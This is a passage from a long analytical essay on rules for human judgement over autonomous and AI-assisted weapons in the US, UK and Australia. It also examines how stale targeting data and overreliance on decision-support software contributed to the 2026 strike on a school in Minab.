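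Human Rights Watch objected to several changes of wording in the 2023 directive. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but the 2023 version required only "sufficient confidence" that they would. The Pentagon also removed the word "control" in several places. An official explained that people kept asking what the word meant and how it differed from judgement.

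Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in the definition of "unintended engagement". The term used to cover force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, but now covers force against those people or objects. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording would exclude damage to civilian infrastructure near a target. The official replied that the Pentagon had meant to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage.

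### The tanks that scattered

In Just Security's example, a brigade sends out a drone swarm on a 20-minute-old sighting of tanks, which then scatter. Whether the swarm needs senior review can depend on the new definition. The directive lists a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so at launch an operator has selected the targets, and the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It is unclear whether the operator's choice still covers each tank once the formation has broken up.

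If a surveillance drone has kept every tank in view since the commander chose the formation, the tanks probably still count as the group he chose. It shouldn't matter that they are now further apart, because they are the same vehicles and the operator could have selected them one by one at the start.

The case is much weaker if nobody has tracked the tanks. If they can travel at 20 km/h across country, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within about 6.7 km of its starting point, an area of roughly 140 km². A swarm searching that area may recognise a tank and even its model, but it can't distinguish a tank that fled the formation from one that had been there all week. The directive's definition plainly rules out a target group as broad as every tank of a given model, although Just Security treats it as uncertain how broad a group may be. In this search the software would be selecting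 targets of a certain type, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon, and the brigade has no approval to use it as one.

Real cases would often fall between these two. The swarm might find four tanks of the right model 2 km from where the formation had been, with fresh tracks leading to them. They are probably the same tanks, but the directive does not specify what level of confidence is enough.

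A further problem remains even if the swarm identifies every tank correctly. The commander approved a strike on a formation in an open field, and one of the tanks has now parked between two farmhouses. She may well have selected that tank, but nobody has judged whether destroying it is worth the likely harm to the people inside the houses. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not address this problem, because it concerns only who chose the target.

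The rule that a weapon must stop or ask an operator when it cannot keep to the commander's intentions is more useful. Besides time and area, it covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If the commander meant to attack only tanks in open ground, the swarm should stop or ask when it finds one beside a house. If the enemy is jamming the radio, it can only stop. But somebody has to turn her intention into a setting before launch, such as no attacks within 300 metres of a building. If her order was to destroy any tank in the search area until three o'clock, the swarm could attack the tank beside the house without departing from her stated intentions.

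Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike on one of the scattered tanks. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, she could be, provided she knew at launch that the swarm might hunt the tanks separately.

### Who decides what is appropriate

Human Rights Watch's central criticism is that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. The American government had already addressed this in an August 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It argued that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even the functions of a single weapon. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that described the standard as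 deliberately vague for much the same reason.

The United States is right that the level of human judgement has to vary. The crew of a warship may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and making them approve every shot could get them killed without protecting any civilians. A drone that searches a town gives its users more time and puts far more people at risk. But a standard can vary between weapons and still be definite for each one. For a particular munition, officials could write down that it may search at most 5 km² for 30 minutes, and that an operator must confirm any target near a building. The directive doesn't require them to publish such limits.

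The directive partly specifies who decides what level of human judgement is appropriate. For weapons that reach the senior review, three officials decide whether the design and training meet the standard. The service decides for exempt weapons through its ordinary procedures. Outsiders see neither decision, so after a strike that kills civilians they cannot compare what the operators did with what the officials thought appropriate. This seems a stronger objection than the vagueness of the word "appropriate".

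Human Rights Watch also wants outright bans on weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The American government argued in another 2018 paper that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. But the benefit has to be demonstrated for each weapon, and the Pentagon does not release the test results needed to do so.

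The directive does not bind the CIA, which has taken part in armed drone strikes. Exports go through the existing procedures for arms transfers, and Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control over a weapon once it leaves the country.

### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to renew the policy only once a decade. EPIC, an American privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline for the update was 3 September 2026.

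The memorandum does not specify which rules should change. The update is meant to keep pace with AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the administration's wider policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum never uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only when it accuses competitors of neglecting it. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. "Controllable" also brings back a form of "control", a word the Pentagon was deleting in 2023.

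Horowitz has since left the Pentagon for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. An introduction to his assessment with Vinh Nguyen, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A clear chain of command helps establish who answers for a strike, but it does not guarantee that anybody judged the strike beforehand, since a general with full authority can order a swarm launched that nobody will supervise.

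By November 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update to the 2023 directive. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters within the same 90 days. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should find out even if the public doesn't. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel has approved its own rules, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

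Just Security hopes that the update will explain how narrow a specific target group must be. If the Pentagon allowed a group to include every tank of one model, the brigade's swarm could search all 140 km² and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon, so no senior official would have to review it first.

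## British and Australian rules on human involvement

Britain's standard, like the American one, varies with the weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The ministry says live supervision isn't always practical. For example, the defences of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to detect a missile and open fire faster than a human could react.

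The policy does not limit the use of set parameters as a form of control to ships, so the captain who restricts her loitering munition to 5 km² of farmland for two hours has also exercised control. The ministry wants the right type of control considered case by case, so the policy alone does not determine whether her restrictions were enough.

### Owners, records and limits

The detailed rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It covers most military AI, including software that picks out objects in surveillance video and software that suggests courses of action to a commander. A program that only recommends targets therefore falls under JSP 936, but apparently not under the American directive.

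JSP 936 also adopts the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" for what context-appropriate involvement is meant to achieve. Article 36 wanted control over each attack, but the ministry wants control over a system's operation and effects. The ministry allows people to be involved at any point from design to disposal, so some of their involvement may come years before a strike.

Project teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who approves it. "Severe" and "critical" risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. "Major" risks go to a defence-wide committee, and the individual service or command can approve anything lower. Teams rate the risk that remains if all safeguards are in place and working as intended, which could make the ratings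 too low. If a munition seems only moderately risky because an operator will be watching it, the army can approve it by itself, but the rating will be too low whenever the operator has six other screens to watch.

Each service or command must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper checks. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Under the 2022 policy, the person formally responsible for a system should refuse it unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks.

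For every agreed setting in which a force will use a system, someone must set out where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. If the setting changes, they must review both. Senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions about risk, and each service or command must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of assurance that auditors can check. Teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology wherever the risk is major or worse. Because these records are about systems, they would help an investigator find out who accepted a munition into service, but not what was on the captain's screen before she launched it.

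She may not have known why the munition selected a particular lorry either. The ministry accepts that explaining a machine-learning system's individual decisions can be "difficult or impossible", and relies instead on testing the system's overall performance, which is less than Article 36 asked for. The ministry offers some protection against blind reliance on software. It says staff should identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator, and an expert should check the AI's output when it supports risky decisions.

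Teams must also set bounds on a system's behaviour, such as limits on area, time or function. If a system in service exceeds acceptable bounds, the force must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. All these duties are less strict than they appear, because a cover note describes the rulebook as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

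Britain's Ministry of Defence prohibits few things outright. Forces may not deploy AI without clear lines of responsibility, or adopt it without enough confidence in it for the risk involved. The ministry also rejects weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. It has no list of forbidden systems, because it holds that the way a system performs a task matters, rather than the task itself. Unlike the Red Cross, it proposes no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

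The UK Government told the United Nations in 2024 that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defined as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. This definition makes the assurance almost circular. A munition that searches for targets by itself for two hours does not count as fully autonomous if an officer set suitable limits and is responsible for the result.

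In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign made an early complaint that the policy lacked detail, though they welcomed its recognition that there is a line machines should not cross. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, but the ministry did not involve the panel in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Much of the missing detail may be in the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. The public cannot read the toolkit, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory.

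### Whether Britain has changed its policy

In late May 2026, the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that a human must be in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required", because its enemies would not care about having one. He insisted that this was consistent with current policy.

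Carns was probably right, because the 2022 policy never required a human to choose each target. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. If he meant that an officer would set the limits and a missile would find and strike targets within them, the policy allows it. But the Financial Times also reported that some officials want to make human involvement optional. That would change the policy, which lets the form of involvement vary but always requires some.

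An accident in Latvia that month may show how limits set beforehand can fail. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones struck a Latvian oil facility. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had been sent against a Russian oil facility and locked on to the wrong one by themselves after being jammed. If so, a limit on where they could strike might not have helped, because a drone can stay inside a boundary only if it can determine its position.

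The ministry's earlier statements were firmer than Carns's remarks. In an undated answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, it called its position "clear and unchanged" and promised meaningful human involvement from development to deployment. In February 2026 the government launched a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, saying the rules must suit "the current era of threat". On 30 June the UK Ministry of Defence published *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which promises new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use. These frameworks could keep the 2022 standard, loosen it, or add the detail campaigners wanted.

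The same plan puts £1.8 billion over four years into a network connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons, so that British forces can strike faster. A new AI taskforce will work in sprints of six to nine months, and its priorities include swarms of uncrewed systems. A senior officer who must accept the risk of such a swarm will have much less time to learn how it behaves than they would with a missile that took ten years to develop.

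### The Australian system of control

Australia calls its approach a system of control. It spreads restraint across design, training, orders and review, instead of relying on the last person to approve a strike. If the captain's munition were Australian, its designers might make it ignore any vehicle without launch tubes, and lawyers might clear it only for open country. Instructors would teach her how often it makes mistakes at dusk. A general's orders might keep it a kilometre from villages, and after the strike reviewers would tell the designers what it had hit.

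Involving these people is attractive because most of them have more time than the captain. A lawyer may spend months reviewing a weapon that the captain has ten minutes to decide whether to launch. If someone has already ruled out attacks on villages, there are also fewer mistakes the captain can make.

An Australian Defence policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, to follow the department's values and to have proportionate controls. But according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet when software recommends a target, an ally owns the software and there are only seconds to decide. The United States, Britain and NATO each have their own wording, and Australia has not chosen between them. (The article gives Britain's as "appropriate human oversight", but JSP 936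 does not use that phrase.) In practice, according to the article, Australians working with allies follow whichever standard the ally built into the tool. British rules, by contrast, require the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

The article opens with a scene, without making clear whether it happened. At 2.47 in the morning, an ally's model recommends one of seven targets on a list, with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the Australian commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. There is no procedure to follow, so the commander invents one, first asking the lawyer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The strike goes well, and the commander keeps thinking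 about it for six months.

A score of 0.94 may reflect only how the model performed on its test data. Even if it meant a 94% chance that the target was correctly identified, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one of the seven targets was wrong, assuming they all had the same score and their errors were independent.

### Five draft procedures

An article in The Cove proposes five procedures that units could develop and try out. They are not doctrine, and the article calls them "exemplars only".

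In the simplest option, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander repeats each item aloud before authorising the strike. This would stop a commander from approving a target without knowing that it came from software, although people can repeat words without thinking about them.

A second procedure attaches a warning to a recommendation if the model's training data came from an ally or an unknown source, or if the model was recently updated. The warning does not stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must record and review. Under another draft, a second officer must agree to any strike above a chosen level of expected civilian harm and to any recommendation from an ally's system. The unit would decide the officer's rank and the longest delay it could accept.

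The legal officer would also have a script of five questions. After any strike based on an AI recommendation, a review would record the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target and any warning about the data. Higher headquarters would collect these records to improve doctrine. The records would also show what the commander knew at the time, which the British paperwork leaves out.

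The legal script would probably change the most in those 90 seconds. Suppose the target is a truck with tubes on its back at the edge of a village. The lawyer first asks whether the truck is a lawful target on the evidence they hold "independent of the AI". The commander can no longer cite the AI's score of 0.94, so she has to ask the ally for a drone picture or a patrol's report. If nothing arrives in time, she should let the opportunity pass.

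Next the lawyer asks whether the strike is still proportionate given the estimate of civilian harm. To answer, she checks whether anyone has updated the estimate since the truck parked beside a house. The third question is where the data came from and which warnings apply. The fourth, which she had to think of herself in the original scene, is whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the ally's rules allow.

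Finally, the lawyer asks what she would want to know if she had ten more seconds. She might ask whether anyone has entered the nearest house since dark. The lawyer's question seems the most useful of the five because it brings out a doubt she might otherwise keep to herself.

Five questions are difficult to get through in 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. The draft also does not specify what happens when an answer is unsatisfactory. A unit that adopted it should add that a "no" to the first, second or fourth question stops the strike. The article ends with a reminder that officers can say no, but a written rule would make that easier when it is 2.47 in the morning and an ally is waiting on the radio.

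### Many checks and one decision

Spreading control over several checks helps most when the checks are independent. As a rough calculation, suppose that four checks each catch 70% of mistaken targets. If they fail independently, fewer than 1 mistake in 100 gets past all four. But if all four rely on the same 16 hours of intelligence, an error in it may mislead everyone, and in the worst case 30 in 100 get through. A second officer may therefore add a great deal of protection by watching a separate camera feed, but adds little by looking at the same screen.

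Checks made years earlier also go out of date. The Cove reports that Australian policy requires a legal review when Defence acquires a system, and suggests another whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model behind targeting software. Without that later review, the commander may be relying on a lawyer's opinion about a different model.

Spreading control also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else has dealt with a problem, as when designers leave it to the captain to allow for a munition's mistakes. JSP 936 is meant to prevent this by requiring a named person who is ultimately accountable for a system's use in each setting. Naming someone helps after a strike, but it helps beforehand only if that person can see the target and stop the attack. A civil servant who accepted the risk two years earlier can do neither.

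On balance, spreading control over many steps should strengthen judgement, provided the earlier steps leave the commander fewer and easier choices and she keeps the power to refuse. But those steps cannot make the last choice for her. A designer can reduce the number of pipe lorries that a munition mistakes for launchers, and a lawyer can keep it out of towns, but neither can know what destroying one launcher is worth on a particular night, or whether a family has moved into the farmhouse beside it. Nobody will weigh those two things unless the commander does so before she authorises the strike or launches the munition.

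## American targeting doctrine and the strike on a school in Minab

The Australian commander had only 90 seconds to decide. But many targets in the first days of a war are bases, depots and radar sites that don't move, so staff can study them for years before anyone orders an attack. Under American doctrine, much of the protection for civilians comes from that preparation. A commander who approves hundreds of targets at once has little time for each and depends on what the staff have recorded.

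### How staff prepare a planned target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition, describes a targeting cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, and staff then match weapons to them. The commander next approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces. In the fifth phase, which includes the kill chain, units plan and carry out the attacks. Staff then assess the results.

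Suppose an enemy navy keeps anti-ship missiles in a storehouse on the coast, and a primary school stands 150 metres away behind a wall. Analysts begin with the whole coastal missile force and work out how losing the storehouse would affect it. They then open an electronic folder of intelligence, plans and legal information on the building, and choose the exact points to hit. They also have to establish what the building is used for. The Joint Chiefs concede that this is often difficult and that analysts must infer it from known facts, since a satellite picture doesn't show what is inside.

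Intelligence agencies can then check whether the analysts have described the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs call this vetting and make it optional. The commander asks for it when she thinks there is a high risk that the staff have mistaken a target's function, or when a building may serve both soldiers and civilians. She does not have to accept the agencies' answers. The Joint Chiefs argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave them less time for the risky ones.

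The next step is validation, in which a board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The board can rule that the law allows an attack on a missile store, but the ruling depends on the evidence that the building is one. Aftergood (2016) reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* that, according to an official manual on target development, a lack of "due diligence" can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

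### The no-strike list and the estimate of harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the detailed rules for schools. A course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer edition, from July 2024, so some details may have changed. The 2015 instruction puts schools in the most sensitive category of protected places, along with hospitals, refugee camps and dams. Staff may add a school to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it. A school can lose its protection if the enemy stores weapons there, but the command must take it off the list before approving a strike.

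The instruction also requires staff to assume that a school building inside a military base is still a school unless they have confirmed otherwise, and to record it as a separate facility with its own outline. The base then goes on the target list and the school on the no-strike list. Whenever one list changes, staff compare it with the others.

Staff produce a first version of the no-strike list by searching the military's main intelligence database for the codes for schools, clinics, mosques and so on. The search finds a school only if somebody has given the school the right code.

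Collateral damage estimation then works through five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Which protected places and people are within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
4. How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that be excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher level?

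In the example, a large bomb dropped on the middle of the storehouse might break the school's walls. Planners can choose a smaller bomb, move the aimpoint to the far end of the building, set the fuse so that the bomb explodes inside, and attack at night. If the school is still within the danger area, analysts use population density tables to estimate the casualties. They learn all this in a five-day course. Commands should also make sure that the images used for the estimate are no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area.

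If the expected harm exceeds a limit set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision never rests on a number alone. Some commanders have also worked under a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which limits the expected civilian casualties they may approve. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that having such a figure forces officers to discuss how many casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is already rigorous.

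Before the attack, units check that the target still matters and that they have located it accurately. For planned targets, this check mostly confirms earlier decisions, though it can lead units to change or cancel the attack.

These rules should work fairly well for the storehouse, because the staff know about the school. They are much weaker when the staff do not know a school is there, because the staff then leave it out of their estimate of the expected harm, and its presence does not lead them to refer the decision to anyone more senior.

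### What happened in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the base.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Amnesty's figures leave 36 adults, more than twice the 14 in the Iranian count. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*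 (2026) gave at least 175. Bloomberg News estimated in June that 120 children had died. Its later investigation put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. By 11 March, unnamed American officials had told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. On 10 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had alleged that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If this school had been used that way, it might have lost its protection, but the reported findings describe a mistake about what the building was. Experts told the newspaper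 that standing beside or even inside a base does not make a school a lawful target.

The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign. Lawmakers said he submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was nearly finished, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Six weeks later, the Associated Press (2026) found that the Pentagon had still published nothing, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An official quoted by CNN, in a version carried by KEYT, said the failures needed further study because they went back years and involved several layers.

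Most public knowledge of the strike's causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. Bloomberg's September investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, so the broad outline is probably right, though individual details are less certain.

A fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations reported that month that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about another American strike carried out on the same day as the first. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, to which the mission belongs, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Amnesty International had also called the strike unlawful, saying that the United States had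 failed to take all feasible precautions.

### How old the information was

The school and the base shared one compound in 2013. Satellite pictures analysed by the Washington Post and outside experts show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. By 2018, commercial pictures showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school was operating openly.

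In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, people reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main database.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. If so, the images' age was about 28 times the 90-day limit in the 2015 instruction. The report is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which already showed the pitch and the painted walls. The military's images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the school without anyone recognising it. More recent images would solve only the first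 problem, because an analyst who expects barracks may mistake a playground for a parade ground.

### What part the software played

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff organise information, including about targets. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

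Officials said that some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do in this case. Zee News pointed out that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or selected the school by itself. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but added that users can come to expect more from a system than its contract requires.

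CNN had given a different account in July. Its sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. They also said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Both accounts may be true. Staff could have trusted Maven to catch errors while their commanders overrode warnings that seem to have come from the databases behind the targeting work rather than from Maven. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. The military needs better ways to find stale records if nobody knew this one was stale. If commanders knew and went ahead, more alerts will not help unless someone has to act on them.

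Whether the commander was warned also affects who should answer for the deaths. If liability follows the chain of decision, as Quéguiner argues, a commander who had no warning that the record was years old could reasonably blame those who kept the database. A commander who was told, and approved the strike anyway to save time, would find it much harder to call the result an honest mistake.

The database had been wrong for years before the war, and a slower staff using the same record could have made the same error, so on the evidence so far it would be wrong to say that AI caused the strike. The more plausible criticism is that the software let Central Command prepare targets much faster than people could check them, and gave some of the staff the impression that it was checking them. The speed was also due to whoever ordered an extensive air assault and set its timetable.

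Bloomberg News reported that the military also used AI tools from Anthropic in its operations against Iran, but did not connect them to Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. "Semi-autonomous" is a fair description if it means that a weapon attacks a target people have selected. Humans were in the loop in Minab, and the children died because those people had the wrong information about the building.

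### Which check should have caught the school

Target development was the proper stage to catch the error, because its purpose is to establish what a building is. Analysts had about a decade to notice that this building had changed, and the 2019 analyst did. If that analyst's note had reached the main database, staff would have had a reason to record the school as a separate facility and put it on the no-strike list.

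Without that correction, the no-strike list could do little. Staff draw it from the same database as the targets, so it is not an independent safeguard. A school with a military code does not appear in a search for schools, and comparing the two lists would not have revealed a conflict.

Estimating collateral damage has a similar weakness. An analyst looks for civilians near the target, but positive identification of the target is mainly someone else's job, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff made explicit in the 2015 edition. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the analyst does not count the people inside as bystanders. The estimate might include nearby houses and a clinic but leave out well over a hundred children. Because the estimate would be far too low, the strike would probably not need approval from anyone more senior. The rule that sends dangerous strikes to higher officials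 therefore fails when the staff have made the worst mistakes.

The 90-day rule was a better safeguard because it drew on evidence from outside the database. An analyst who opened a recent picture to study the surroundings might well have seen the football pitch. But the 2015 instruction says only that commands "should" ensure the pictures are recent, and a footnote adds that the rule does not require anyone to refresh the database. It isn't publicly known whether Central Command waived the rule, ignored it, or followed it without recognising the school.

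Vetting might also have caught the error, since a building on the edge of a base with new walls and its own entrance warrants a second review. But vetting is optional, and commanders are supposed to request it for targets that already look doubtful. Nothing in the main database raised doubts, and the note that did was in another system. The warnings that CNN described could have made up for this if a stale record had automatically triggered vetting.

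The staff could have asked for a new picture of every target during the final check before launch. That was probably the worst stage to do it, because they had more than 1,000 targets to strike in a day.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had built its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme partly to supply such second opinions. Its staff map where civilians live and work, judge who is likely to be near a target, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. According to ProPublica, whose findings Straight Arrow News summarised, about 200 people once worked on the programme, including roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former personnel told ProPublica that the Trump administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission and left most commands with no more than one adviser. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though officials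 later refilled a handful of the posts.

No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack, officials told Bloomberg. The inquiry reportedly lists the cuts among the causes of the strike, but this does not prove that a full team would have prevented it. If a careful review takes two hours, a figure assumed here for illustration, ten people working ten hours a day could review 1,000 targets in 20 days. One person working the same hours could have reviewed perhaps one in seven of those targets in the month before the war.

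A full team would also have needed the authority to delay a strike. If commanders overrode warnings in their own system to save time, they might have overridden an adviser too. Still, an adviser who points out a playground inside the target area is harder to ignore than a label that marks a thousand records as out of date.

### The revision of April 2026

The Joint Chiefs' unpublished revision of the targeting doctrine dates from April 2026, about two months after the strike. It adds material on reducing civilian harm, but Bloomberg News could not tell whether it reflects lessons from the Iran war. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process that had taken several years. The previous update dates from September 2024. Because neither version is public, outsiders cannot check whether vetting is still optional or whether the age of a target record now matters.

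A new chapter on the future of targeting has attracted the most attention. In it, the Joint Staff says that humans currently start each action, and expects a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be "on the loop", monitoring the system, instead of "in the loop". The Joint Staff adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

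Other parts of the revision are more cautious. The Joint Staff tells commanders to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also says that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but the document does not supply any. An appendix on automation states that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use.

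The Minab strike gives little reason to trust monitoring as a safeguard. People had to develop the target, approve it and order the strike, and at each step somebody could have asked what the building was. If software had started the attack and an officer had only watched, the strike would have gone ahead unless she objected. To object, she would have needed to know more than the people who approved the real strike, and she would probably have had less time.

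### The case for more automated checking

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that the remedy may be more AI. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. The Joint Staff similarly argues in the revised doctrine that AI can quickly compare data from several platforms to test whether information about a target is true. Google Earth showed a play area at the Minab site about nine years before the strike, and looking it up would have taken almost no effort.

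To illustrate such a check with invented figures, suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets contain a protected place that is missing from the database. The software correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, so people have 114 targets to examine instead of 1,000. At two hours per target, ten reviewers could finish in a little over two days, and one adviser could finish in about 23. The ordinary checks would have to continue because the software would still miss four protected places.

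Palantir has since updated Maven with similar functions. According to a person familiar with the matter, these re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out or that human reviewers have missed. The person said the functions had already found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many, how serious they were, or how many errors got through. Public sources also have faults. They may be years out of date, show a school without a label, or contain false entries that the enemy has planted to protect a base.

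The best argument for this kind of automation is that it only needs the power to hold back a target. A false alarm wastes some time and may spare a real missile store, but it cannot add a school to the list. Software that proposes targets or starts attacks has no such limit. The main risk is that staff will rely on the new tool and check less themselves, as some officers at Central Command reportedly did with Maven.

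If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon had automated warnings that some records were out of date, and commanders approved the targets anyway. A better check would freeze any target with an old record or a conflicting map entry until a named person had looked at a recent picture and written down what the building was. Commanders could still override the freeze in an emergency, but only one target at a time, signing each decision. This would slow an opening assault on 1,000 targets, though much of the work could be done before the war. The school in Minab, for example, had stood behind its own wall for ten years and could have been identified before the day of the attack.

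## The Patriot missile shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

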